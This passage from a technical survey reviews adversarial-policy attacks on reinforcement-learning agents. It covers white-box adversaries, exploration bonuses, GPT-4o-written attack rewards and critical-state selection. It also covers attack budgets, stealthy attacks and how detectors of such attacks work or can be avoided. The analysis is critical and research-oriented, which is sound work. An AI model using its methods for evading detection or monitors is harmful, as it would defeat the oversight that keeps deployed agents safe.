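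They also count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, whether it confuses the victim or plays better football. In a separate experiment, an adversary altered the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, to make it produce toxic text. Reading the activations made training faster, but the final results were similar.

### Training agents for changed environments

White-box adversaries might also help train more robust agents in single-player games. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, the adversary makes small changes to the agent's actions while the agent learns to cope with them. The two train in alternation, so the agent is no longer a frozen victim.

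Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman tested this on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the same research. Three adversaries took turns disturbing each agent, and the white-box adversaries could read its action outputs and last-layer activations. The researchers trained 40 agents with each method, kept the best 20, and tested them without an adversary in 64 environments that varied in mass and friction.

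| Training method | HalfCheetah's average reward | Hopper's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| White-box adversaries | 1019 | 716 |

The workshop paper concludes that white-box adversaries make agents more robust, but its evidence is weak. Only one of the four comparisons, the one with black-box adversaries for Hopper, has a p-value below 0.05 (0.009). The others range from 0.085 to 0.111.

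The longer paper, apparently the later version, no longer makes this claim. In its new HalfCheetah experiment, agents trained against white-box adversaries did better than those trained without an adversary (p = 0.036), but not clearly better than those trained against black-box adversaries. Training with an adversary seems to help, but there is no good evidence that the adversary needs to read the agent's network.

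### What the attacker needs

Access matters twice, first while the adversary trains and again when it plays against the real victim.

| Attack | Needed during training | Needed during play |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Games against the victim and their results | The adversary's own observations |
| Wu and colleagues | The victim's observations and actions | The adversary's own observations |
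| Guo and colleagues | Both players' rewards | The adversary's own observations |
| Bui and colleagues (APIL) | The victim's state and actions, and both players' rewards | The adversary's own observations and the imitator's input |
| Casper and colleagues | The victim's internal values | The victim's internal values at every step |

Wu and colleagues can discard their victim model after training, but APIL's adversary needs its imitator in every game. Bui and colleagues describe the imitator as receiving the victim's current state, which an attacker may not fully know outside a simulator. Training the imitator on the adversary's own observations would avoid this problem, but its predictions might be less accurate.

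A stolen copy of the network isn't enough for a white-box attack either. The attacker has to feed the copy the same observations the victim receives and get the result before choosing an action. If the victim has an LSTM, the copy must also process every observation from the start of the game to reproduce the victim's memory. Casper and colleagues note that open-source licences can force developers to publish their code, but published code doesn't necessarily include the trained weights.

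They therefore expect white-box attacks to be most useful to developers, who have full access to their own agents, and argue that outside auditors may need the same access. If the victim has no memory and both players see the same state, a black-box adversary with enough training could win at least as often as the white-box one, so developers can also use white-box attacks to learn about the threat from ordinary attackers.

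An attacker without access to the victim's network could train an imitator and read the imitator's internal values instead. Casper and colleagues suggest attacks based on a learned model of the victim as future work. Such attacks may be less effective than those that read the real network. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that attacks that alter the victim's observations were weaker when they relied on a substitute for its network, partly because they overfitted to the substitute. But *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) successfully uses imitators to calculate changes to several agents' observations. Wu and colleagues found that the real network worked no better than their imitation, but they used the networks only to calculate a training signal.

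Other attackers may have access to the victim's observations but not its network. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes this access but uses it to redesign the adversary's reward and to find moments when a bad action would harm the victim most.

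## Finding weaknesses when wins are rare

An adversary that can predict the victim's next action still has to learn how to use the prediction. If the only reward comes at the end of the game, the adversary can't start learning until it wins.

Suppose an adversary moving at random wins 1 game in 1,000. Its first win takes 1,000 games on average, but the chance of no win in that many games is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$, and the adversary needs about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of at least one win. A game of You Shall Not Pass can last 500 time steps, so a batch of 16,384 steps, the size Gleave and colleagues used, holds about 33 full-length games. At that length, PPO would process about 30 batches on average before reaching one with a win. Even then, one win doesn't show which of the adversary's movements caused it.

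PPO explores by adding random noise to each action, which rarely produces a sustained movement. Suppose an attack requires the adversary to twist one joint the same way for 20 steps, and the noise at each step has the right sign half the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million.

Researchers have tried to give the adversary a training signal before it wins. Some add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and others have a language model write a more detailed reward function.

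### Four bonuses for exploration

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *IMAP*, propose four bonuses. The name stands for "intrinsically motivated adversarial policy", where "intrinsic" means that the training algorithm generates the reward instead of the game. The attacker sees the state of the game and whether the victim succeeds, but not the victim's rewards. The adversary maximises

$$J_{AP}(\pi_\alpha)+\tau J_I(\pi_\alpha),$$

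where $J_{AP}$ is minus the victim's success rate, $J_I$ is one of the bonuses, and $\tau$ is its weight.

The bonuses depend on $d(s)$, the share of time the game spends in state $s$ when the current adversary plays the victim, with later steps discounted.

**State coverage** is the entropy of $d$:

$$J_{SC}=-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

State entropy is high when the adversary spreads its time over many states. With four possible states, spending 97% of the time in one and 1% in each of the others gives an entropy of 0.17 nats, while spending equal time in all four gives 1.39 nats.

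**Policy coverage** takes earlier rounds of training into account. If $d_i$ is the distribution from round $i$, then

$$\rho(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}d_i(s),\qquad J_{PC}=-\sum_s\rho(s)\ln\rho(s).$$

An adversary that visits the same range of states in every round keeps earning the state-coverage bonus, but its policy-coverage bonus shrinks as its visits to those states accumulate.

**Risk** is the only bonus with a destination. The attacker picks a state $s^*$ in which the victim seems vulnerable, and the adversary earns more the closer it brings the victim's state $s_\nu$ to it:

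$$J_R=-\sum_s d(s)\,\lVert s_\nu-s^*\rVert.$$

Zheng and colleagues suggest the victim's starting state as a natural choice. This makes sense for a runner, which loses if it never leaves the start, but less sense for a sumo wrestler, which starts the match standing and in no particular danger.

**Divergence** pays the adversary for behaving differently from its own past policies. A *mimic* network $\pi_m$ learns to imitate those policies, and the bonus is the KL divergence between the current policy and the mimic:

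$$J_D=\sum_s d(s)\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_m(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

It does not depend on the victim, so an adversary could earn it by waving its arms in new ways that have no effect on the game.

### Turning coverage into a reward at every step

PPO requires a reward at each time step, but coverage is a property of the whole distribution. Zheng and colleagues therefore differentiate $J_I$ with respect to $d(s)$ and use the derivative as the reward for being in state $s$. The derivative is how much the bonus would grow if the adversary spent slightly more time in that state. For state coverage, it is $-\ln d(s)-1$, which is large for rarely visited states.

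The robots' positions and velocities vary continuously, so the attacker can't simply count visits. Zheng and colleagues instead measure the distance from $s$ to its $K$-th nearest neighbour among recorded states, and use

$$d(s)\approx\frac{1}{\lVert s-s_K\rVert}.$$

A state is rare if the nearest recorded states are far away, so its bonus is the logarithm of that distance. A standard density estimate would raise the distance to the power of the number of dimensions, but after the logarithm this only rescales the bonus and adds a constant. A state at a distance of 2 from its neighbour earns about 3 more than a state at a distance of 0.1 ($\ln 20\approx3$).

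| Bonus | Reward at each step | What the attacker stores |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Log distance to the neighbour in the latest batch, minus 1 | The latest batch |
| Policy coverage | Log distance to the neighbour in all batches so far, minus 1 | Every batch |
| Risk | Minus the distance from the victim's state to $s^*$ | The chosen state |
| Divergence | KL divergence from the mimic | The mimic network |

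In two-player games, Zheng and colleagues apply each coverage bonus separately to the part of the state that describes the adversary and the part that describes the victim:

$$J=(1-\xi)\,J(\text{adversary's states})+\xi\,J(\text{victim's states}).$$

The constant $\xi$ sets the balance between them.

### Keeping the bonus from replacing the attack

Once the adversary has found a weakness, it may go on looking for new situations instead of exploiting it. An attacker could fade the bonus out on a fixed schedule, as Bansal and colleagues did with their reward for standing and walking, but would have to find a good schedule for each game. Zheng and colleagues' *bias reduction* adjusts the weight automatically. It starts from the requirement that each new policy should attack at least as well as the previous one:

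$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{AP}(\pi)+J_I(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{AP}(\pi)\ge J_{AP}(\pi_k).$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, which acts as a price for breaking the requirement, turns this into a single objective:

$$J_{AP}(\pi)+J_I(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_{AP}(\pi)-J_{AP}(\pi_k)\big).$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ and dropping the constant leaves $J_{AP}+\tau J_I$, with $\tau=1/(1+\lambda)$. After each round, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

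$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\eta\big(J_{AP}(\pi_{k+1})-J_{AP}(\pi_k)\big).$$

If the attack gets worse, $\lambda$ rises and the bonus loses weight. In this invented example, $\eta=10$:

| Round | Adversary's success rate | $\lambda$ | Weight of the bonus, $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 (it can't go below zero) | 1 |

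Because the changes to $\lambda$ accumulate, it always equals $\eta$ times the gap between the adversary's best success rate so far and its current one. An adversary that keeps improving, or stays at its best, therefore keeps the full bonus until the end. Zheng and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as growing during training, so that the adversary explores first and concentrates on winning later, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The update also responds only after the attack has got worse, so it can't ensure the steady improvement they claim.

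However, measured success rates fluctuate, and when $\eta$ is large, even a small dip greatly reduces the weight of the bonus. With $\eta=50$, a dip of five percentage points reduces the weight to 0.29. This may be why larger values of $\eta$ worked better when Zheng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 50 in single-robot tasks.

### Results of policy coverage in two games

For two-player games, Zheng and colleagues report results only for policy coverage with bias reduction. They chose it partly because policy coverage had the best average result in single-robot tasks, where the attacker altered the victim's observations. The risk bonus worked very well in some of those tasks and hardly at all in others. There is no evidence on whether state coverage, risk or divergence helps against an opponent in a shared environment, or on how much of the improvement comes from bias reduction.

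| Game | Baseline attack | Policy coverage with bias reduction |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 59.64% | 83.91% |
| Kick and Defend | 47.02% | 56.96% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the baseline adversary collapsed and stayed on the ground, while the new one moved to intercept the runner and made it fall. The baseline was already winning more than half its games, so a shortage of wins can't explain why it stopped improving. It had probably settled on a tactic that worked fairly well, and small random changes to that tactic did not lead to anything better. The bonus pushed the new adversary to try other tactics.

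The best of Gleave and colleagues' five adversaries won 86% of the time in the same game without any bonus, which is higher than the 83.91% that Zheng and colleagues describe as state of the art. Zheng and colleagues' adversary may also be winning through ordinary good blocking, which they call a natural skill. They do not report a test with the runner's view of the adversary masked, so it is unclear how much the adversary relies on what the runner sees.

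The baseline's 47% win rate in Kick and Defend hardly counts as a successful attack, because untrained goalkeepers already win up to half their games. Zheng and colleagues point out that the goalkeeper has less to explore because the rules confine it to a small area.

Their most informative experiment varied $\xi$. The attack worked about equally well when the bonus covered both players' states ($\xi=0.5$) and when it covered only the victim's ($\xi=1$). When it covered only the adversary's states ($\xi=0$), the success rate fell to about 60%, the same as the baseline's. The bonus therefore helped by rewarding the adversary for drawing new behaviour out of the victim rather than for moving in new ways itself. The paper concludes that the adversary's term is the critical one, which contradicts its own formula. The experiment is also a reason to doubt the divergence bonus, since that bonus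 depends only on the adversary's behaviour.

### Novelty measured through the victim's prospects

A year earlier, Gong and colleagues had added a bonus designed around the victim to Guo and colleagues' reward-gap attack. Their method detects unfamiliar states with a technique from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which uses two neural networks. The *target* network has fixed random weights, and the *predictor* network learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent visits. The predictor's error is small for states like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a bonus.

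The 2018 paper illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the digit's share of the mixture rose. In principle, a perfect training algorithm could make the predictor copy the target exactly, and then no state would seem new. Zheng and colleagues avoided using prediction errors because the predictor can also forget old states, which then seem new again.

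If the predictor sees the raw observation, any unusual movement earns a bonus, whether or not it affects the victim. Gong and colleagues therefore use the network from the reward-gap attack that estimates the victim's expected reward, $V^\nu$. The attacker trains it by minimising

$$\Big(V^\nu(s_t)-\big(r^\nu_t+\gamma V^\nu(s_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2.$$

Before producing its estimate, the network condenses the state into 256 numbers in its last hidden layer, written $\phi(s)$. These numbers should contain the information that matters for the victim's reward. The target $g$ and the predictor $\hat g$ receive $\phi(s)$ instead of the raw state, and the bonus is

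$$e_t=\big\lVert\hat g(\phi(s_t))-g(\phi(s_t))\big\rVert^2.$$

A blocker that waves its arm in a new way changes the raw state. If the movement does not affect the runner's chances, $\phi(s)$ should stay almost the same and the bonus should be small. A movement that makes the runner lean in a new way should change $\phi(s)$ and earn a larger bonus.

A separate value network predicts future bonuses, and the algorithm uses these predictions to compute a bonus advantage for each action. It multiplies this by a constant and adds it to the adversary's ordinary advantage. Training otherwise follows the reward-gap attack, including its clipped victim term. The attack uses six networks: the adversary's policy, three value networks, the target and the predictor.

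The predictor trains only on the adversary's games, so a position that the victim has encountered thousands of times is still new to the predictor early in training. The bonus is therefore less specific than Gong and colleagues suggest when they say that it leads the adversary to states that are unfamiliar to the victim. It also doesn't distinguish states that are bad for the victim from states that are good for it; only the reward-gap terms do. Because $V^\nu$ keeps learning, $\phi(s)$ can change for a state that the adversary has visited many times, which makes the state seem new again.

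The attacker in this method trains a substitute for the victim's value function, so it doesn't need access to the original. Zheng and colleagues say it does, and reject the method as a comparison for that reason. But training the substitute requires the victim's rewards, which their attacker can't observe either.

### Gains in six games

Gong and colleagues compared the reward-gap attack with two versions of the bonus, one calculated from the raw observation and one from $\phi(s)$. They trained each adversary with five random seeds, for 20 million steps in the robot games and 1.5 million in StarCraft II. The table gives average win rates.

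| Game | Reward-gap attack | With raw novelty | With victim-aware novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Sumo Ants | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Run To Goal Ants | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The victim-aware bonus clearly helped in three games. In Sumo Humans, the gain was too small to mean much with only five runs. In StarCraft II, the reward-gap attack already won almost every match, and the bonus only made training faster.

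In Sumo Ants, neither bonus helped the adversary find a way to win. Wins were rare there, so it should have been a good test of exploration. But the reward gap already favours forcing a draw, and an adversary that risks more losses in search of a win gives up that advantage.

Gong and colleagues report that using $\phi(s)$ instead of the raw observation adds 5.8 points on average across the five robot games. With StarCraft II included, the average is 4.8. More than half of the total gain comes from Run To Goal Ants, in which two ants start face to face and the first to reach its finish line wins. Gong and colleagues also chose the bonus weight separately for each game, using 1 in You Shall Not Pass and Run To Goal Ants and 0.5 in the others. The two games with the higher weight had the largest gains, so tuning may have contributed.

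The improvement from 3% to 27% in Run To Goal Ants is the best evidence that a bonus can help when wins are rare. Gong and colleagues present it as the first adversarial policy to work in a game with low-dimensional observations, but their own tests make this claim doubtful. An ordinary opponent that had never specialised in beating the same victim won 42% of games against it, more than the trained adversary did. Hiding the adversary from the victim lowered the best adversary's win rate only from 30% to 27%, so most of its wins did not depend on the victim seeing it.

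Results from You Shall Not Pass suggest something similar. When Gong and colleagues masked the runner's view, the win rate of the best reward-gap adversary dropped from 72% to 1%, but that of the best curiosity-driven adversary only from 82% to 60%. The curiosity-driven adversary must have learned to obstruct the runner physically as well as to confuse it. Zheng and colleagues' policy-coverage adversary learned to intercept the runner in the same game. Exploration bonuses may therefore find better ordinary tactics as often as they find weaknesses in the victim's network.

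### A reward written by a language model

A bonus for novelty doesn't tell the adversary what to look for. An experienced programmer could write a reward that does, with points for approaching the victim or pushing it off balance. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* gives this job to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The method, called ARCS (Adversarial Rewards and Critical State Identification), runs through these steps:

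1. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four reward functions as computer code.
2. PPO trains an adversary for a short time on each reward, while the program records the win rate and the size of every component of the reward.
3. A second GPT-4o prompt compares the records and picks the best reward.
4. The program adds the chosen code and its training record to the next request, and GPT-4o writes four new versions.

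After four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o, the attacker trains an adversary fully on the selected reward.

The final reward for Sumo Humans combines a standing score, $\Phi_{stand}$, with a combat score, $\Phi_{combat}$. The standing score depends on the height, tilt and speed of the adversary's torso. The combat score depends mainly on the distance to the opponent, with smaller terms for its position in the ring and its balance. If $w$ is the adversary's win rate so far, the combined score is

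$$\Phi(s)=(0.7-0.7w)\,\Phi_{stand}(s)+(0.3+0.7w)\,\Phi_{combat}(s),$$

and the main reward at each step is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. An adversary that never wins gets 70% of its score from standing. At a win rate of 50%, this falls to 35%. Because the reward depends on the change in the score, the adversary can't collect points indefinitely by standing still. Further terms reward wins and penalise losses, long games and wasted energy.

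This resembles the help that Bansal and colleagues gave their wrestlers, except that the adversary's win rate, rather than a fixed schedule, controls the change of emphasis. The idea also came partly from the researchers, who explained all 395 numbers in the wrestler's observation in their prompt, said that the adversary must first learn to stand, and asked for weights that depend on its success.

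The final reward code shows little sign of being tailored to the victim's weaknesses, although the paper describes the rewards that way. The prompt for Sumo Humans suggested that GPT-4o query the victim's policy with altered observations and reward the adversary for finding sensitive ones. None of the three printed reward functions does this, and they no longer take the victim's policy as an input. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary earns points for standing up, staying in front of the runner and lining up with it, which would suit a blocker against any runner. The only victim-specific information in the loop is how well each reward worked against that victim.

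The rewards also include both players' rewards from the game. In Kick and Defend, the code adds 0.4 times the difference between them, so the reward there includes a version of the reward gap.

### Choosing the moments to attack

The second part of ARCS looks for *critical states*, in which a mistake by the victim is especially harmful to it. Wu and colleagues used saliency to estimate when the victim was attending to the adversary. ARCS instead trains a selector network $\pi_M$ that outputs 1 to let the victim act normally or 0 to replace its action with a random one. PPO trains the selector to reduce the victim's reward as much as possible using 20 to 40 replacements. These limits keep the selector from choosing every state or almost none.

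The attacker then fine-tunes the adversary with an additional reward:

$$R_{ft}=(\Delta A-\Delta O)\,\big(1-\pi_M(o_{\nu,t+1})\big),\qquad R_{total}=R+0.3\,R_{ft}.$$

Here, $R$ is the reward that GPT-4o wrote, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta O$ are the changes in the victim's next action and observation. ARCS predicts these changes with the same kinds of learned models that Wu and colleagues use in their deviation loss. The factor on the right makes the additional reward zero except in critical states. The algorithm retrains the selector after every ten updates of the adversary because the critical states may change as the adversary improves.

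The adversary therefore learns how to play from GPT-4o's reward, and uses the selector to learn when to disturb the victim. The researchers tested the two parts separately in three robot games and three driving tasks. In the driving tasks, the adversary controls a car that tries to stop the victim from merging onto a highway, make it miss its exit, or force it to brake by cutting in. Each cell in this table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning on critical states.

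| Task | Win-or-lose reward | Reward gap | GPT-4o's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% → 43% | 51% → 59% | 60% → 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% → 57% | 74% → 79% | 80% → 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% → 75% | 80% → 86% | 87% → 91% |
| Highway merge | 33% → 37% | 38% → 44% | 53% → 60% |
| Highway exit | 28% → 33% | 41% → 45% | 51% → 55% |
| Highway cut-in | 27% → 31% | 33% → 38% | 51% → 54% |

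Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's reward beat the reward gap by 6 to 9 points in the robot games and by 10 to 18 points on the highway. A detailed reward seems to help most in tasks where the simpler attacks usually fail. The researchers give no random seeds or measures of variation, so it is unclear how reliable the smaller differences are. GPT-4o also had 16 attempts at writing a reward, with feedback from the results, while the other attacks used fixed rewards. A fairer comparison would have searched over 16 rewards written by a person or generated by a simple program.

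Fine-tuning added 3 to 8 points whichever reward was used, so the critical-state step doesn't depend on the language model. But fine-tuning also gave the adversary more training and an extra reward for changing the victim's actions. The paper doesn't report fine-tuning with the selector turned off or with randomly chosen states, so the improvement can't be attributed to choosing the right states.

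They tested the selector directly by forcing the victim to take random actions. Doing this at random moments raised the victim's failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points across the six tasks, while the same number of random actions in critical states raised it by 23 to 35 points. In Kick and Defend, for example, the failure rate was 48% without interference, 51% with randomly timed interference and 83% with interference in critical states.

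The comparison may exaggerate how much timing matters. Randomly chosen moments are scattered through the game, while the selector can choose 20 or more steps in a row. A humanoid can probably recover from one bad action but not from a long run of them. Interfering for an unbroken stretch from a random starting time would have shown whether the selector finds critical moments or only groups the bad actions together.

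The adversary can't make the victim act at random. It can only move its own body or car in ways that might lead the victim to react badly, which helps to explain why fine-tuning adds far less than forced mistakes do. The paper's stated assumptions also rule out changing the victim's actions, but the selector learns by replacing them. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the victim in a simulator to find the critical states, even though the finished adversary doesn't need to control the victim's actions.

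## Attackers with partial control and less conspicuous behaviour

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker wins by lying on the ground, so anyone watching could tell from a single picture that something is wrong and stop the game. The attacks described so far also assume that the attacker chooses all of the adversary's actions. An attacker who hijacks someone else's robot may have to compete with the robot's own controller, and may get to choose only some of the robot's actions.

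In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) limit the attacker's control with an *attack budget*, which caps how often the attacker can override the agent's original policy. They argue that a small budget also makes the attack harder to notice, because the agent still behaves normally most of the time.

### Mixing the original policy with the attacker's

Let $\hat\pi_\alpha$ be the agent's original policy, $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ the policy that the attacker trains, and $b$ the attack budget, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then acts according to

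$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)=(1-b)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)+b\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s).$$

At every time step, with probability $b$, the attacker chooses the agent's action. Otherwise, the original policy chooses it. The attacker looks for the policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ that minimizes the victim's expected reward. With $b=1$ the attacker has full control, as in the earlier attacks, and with $b=0$ the agent plays normally.

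The formula mixes the probabilities of the actions. Suppose a blocker normally leans left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 always chooses right. The blocker then leans right with probability $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times1=0.28$, but at each step it still leans fully left or fully right.

The budget applies separately in every state, so an attacker who knows which moments are critical can't save it up early in the game and take over completely later. Sustained movements are also difficult. With a budget of 0.3, the chance of controlling the next ten steps in a row is about 6 in a million, and the original policy may undo the attacker's progress between the steps the attacker controls. This is a reasonable model of constant interference with a controller, but a poor one of a hijacker who has complete control for ten seconds and then loses it.

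An attacker with partial control can still train with PPO, because the original policy is fixed, like the victim's, and both can be treated as part of the environment. The original policy already plays competently, so early wins should be more common. But the attacker's choices have less effect on the result. The gradient of its objective contains the budget $b$ as a factor, so at $b = 0.01$ the benefit of a better action may be hard to distinguish from chance.

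### The earlier single-agent setting

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) uses the same mixture for a single agent. With a fixed probability, an adversary replaces the agent's chosen action with the worst possible one. The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible despite this interference.

In that setting, the victim is the agent that loses control. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the attacker uses the agent that loses control to harm a different agent, whose own actions it never changes. It can therefore harm the victim only by obstructing it or by provoking a bad response.

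*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) points out that this kind of interference is closely related to limits on *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the blocker example, the distance between the original and mixed policies is 0.18. An attacker with a budget of $b$ never changes the policy by more than $b$, but it can't reach every policy within that distance. For example, a blocker that leans right 30% of the time is 0.2 away from the original, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make it lean right at most 28% of the time.

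### How far a small budget can change the game

Imagine playing the same game twice with identical random draws, once normally and once under attack. The two games stay identical until the attacker first gets control. The chance that this has happened within $t$ steps is

$$1-(1-b)^t\le bt,$$

so the distribution of states at step $t$ can't shift by more than this in total variation distance. With a budget of 0.01 and an episode of 100 steps, the attacker controls one action on average, and in 37% of episodes it controls none.

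| Budget | Attacker's actions in 100 steps, on average | Largest possible shift after 10 steps | Largest possible shift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 97% | over 99.9% |

A shift of 100% would mean that the normal and attacked games share no states at that step. These are limits, and the actual shift depends on the game. A single push can send a car off a bridge, while a wrestler may recover immediately from one bad movement.

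Liu and colleagues prove a bound for the whole episode, in which later steps count less. If $\hat d$ and $d$ are the distributions of visited states without and with the attack, then

$$\lVert\hat d-d\rVert_1\le\frac{2\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The paper's proof uses matrices, but averaging the simpler bound $bt$ over the discounted steps gives the same result. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average discounted step is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$. The factor of 2 appears because the $l_1$ distance is twice the total variation distance.

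The $l_1$ distance between two distributions can't exceed 2. With a budget of 0.001, the bound is 0.198, about a tenth of that maximum, so nearly all of the game must look the same. With a budget of 0.01, the bound is 1.98, which rules out almost nothing. Replacing $bt$ with the exact probability gives a tighter bound, $2\gamma b/(1-\gamma+\gamma b)$, but for a budget of 0.3 this still allows 97% of the maximum shift.

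A second bound limits how much an attacker with budget $b$ can harm the victim. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's expected total discounted reward changes by at most $2b/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is $20{,}000\,b$. The total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for budgets below 0.005. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but still conclude that an attacker needs a large enough budget to do serious damage. Their theorem supports this conclusion only for tiny budgets, so the evidence for larger ones has to come from experiments.

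### Damage and state shift in RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues tested the attack in RoboSumo, a set of simulated wrestling games between multi-legged robots. The robots are ants, bugs or spiders, and they observe the same kinds of information as those in the earlier wrestling games. The researchers trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps. They used Kuhn poker, a very small card game, only to study defences.

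The attacker's score against an undefended victim rose with the budget. The score appears to be the win rate plus half the draw rate, the formula Liu and colleagues give for the victim's score. Under this formula, two equal players would each score 0.50.

| Attack budget | Attacker's score | Points above an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

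If the agents were evenly matched before the attack, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 does a little under a quarter of the damage of one with full control, and an attacker with a budget of 0.7 does 70% of it. Liu and colleagues don't give the score without an attack alongside these figures, or say which robots the figures come from. The score of 0.90 implies a win rate of at least 80%, which is far higher than adversaries achieved in Sumo Ants, but the victims and rules differ.

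To measure stealth, the researchers compared the distribution of states in attacked games with that in ordinary games. Their main measure was the *Wasserstein-2 distance*, which is like the work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. They also used KL divergence and Hellinger distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less. In all three games, attacks with budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 shifted the distribution of states less than attacks with full control.

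A weak attack disturbs a game less than a strong one, so a fair comparison needs attacks that win equally often. Liu and colleagues compared two such attacks and found that one with a budget of 0.2 changed the most important parts of the victim's observation much less than one with full control. But full control usually wins far more often than a small budget does, so the full-control attack in this comparison was probably not the strongest one available. The result shows that some attacks are needlessly conspicuous, but not that an attacker can be less conspicuous without winning less often.

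Liu and colleagues compared only the parts of the observation that vary most, but a part that hardly varies can be the best sign of an attack. If an opponent's torso normally stays at one height and the adversary holds it at another, the height varies little in both cases, but a single reading is enough to detect the adversary.

The supplement lists ten of the most variable features each for ordinary games, full-control attacks and constrained attacks. For spiders, the ordinary list shares six features with each attack list, and for ants it shares nine with each. The constrained attack stays closer to normal only for bugs, where its list shares eight features with the ordinary one, compared with five for the full-control attack. This comparison is crude because it ignores the features' values, but it suggests that the advantage of a smaller budget varies between games.

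### Four meanings of "stealthy"

Researchers call an attack stealthy when it changes the victim's observations only slightly, when it interferes at only a few time steps, when the adversary's behaviour looks ordinary, or when a statistical test can't distinguish attacked games from normal ones. An attack can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

Attacks that edit the victim's input are usually judged by how little they change its observations, and Wu and colleagues borrow this standard when they penalize observation change. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a detector for edited images that predicts the next image from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the agent would act very differently on the predicted image than on the one it received. An adversary in a shared environment doesn't edit images, so this kind of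 detector could catch it only if its movements were hard to predict, which isn't the case for an adversary that lies still.

Attacks on only a few time steps can avoid detectors that need a long record. The detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) learns how likely the agent is to take each action after each previous action, and looks for sequences that don't fit. In Pong, it detected all five tested attacks on the input without error. But the method assumes interference throughout the episode, and an attacker who knows this could interfere less often.

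Because that detector monitors the victim's own actions, it might also detect when an adversary has confused a runner. A developer could also monitor the activations in the victim's network, since Gleave and colleagues found that adversaries induce substantially different activations than normal opponents do. With either method, the victim may already be falling when the attack is detected.

Early attacks on agents did not aim for ordinary-looking behaviour. Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no related research that included subtlety in its definition of an adversarial policy. They suggested that a subtle adversary would have to choose actions or follow trajectories similar to a harmless agent's. Liu and colleagues measure something close to this similarity with their state distances. They also published recordings in which agents with smaller budgets look more normal, but did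 not report testing whether human viewers could pick out the attacked games.

In *Identity Concealment Games* (2021), a hostile player moves through a graph towards a set of target states while trying to behave so much like an average, harmless player that its success looks like a coincidence. The objective uses KL divergence, which heavily penalises actions that harmless players almost never take. For example, if harmless players make a movement once in 1,000 steps and an attacker makes it in 10% of steps, an observer would see it an average of ten times in 100 steps instead of 0.1 times. The attack budget has no such penalty because it only limits how often the attacker acts.

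*Illusory Attacks* (2022) studies the strictest standard, statistical undetectability, for attacks on observations. Liu and colleagues describe its approach as keeping the altered observations consistent with the environment's normal dynamics. An adversary that only moves its own body can't violate those dynamics, but it can change how the environment seems to respond to the victim. Liu and colleagues prove that the budget limits this change too, so the probabilities of the next state shift by at most $b$ at each step.

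Small differences at each step add up, though. A blocker that normally leans right 10% of the time does so about 10 times in 100 steps, usually give or take 3. Under attack, it does so about 28 times, give or take 4.5. These figures assume the steps are independent, but even a rough count would usually distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could compare actions. They reply that actions are often private in decentralised systems, but in a wrestling match both players can see each other move.

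### Detectors tested on compromised teammates

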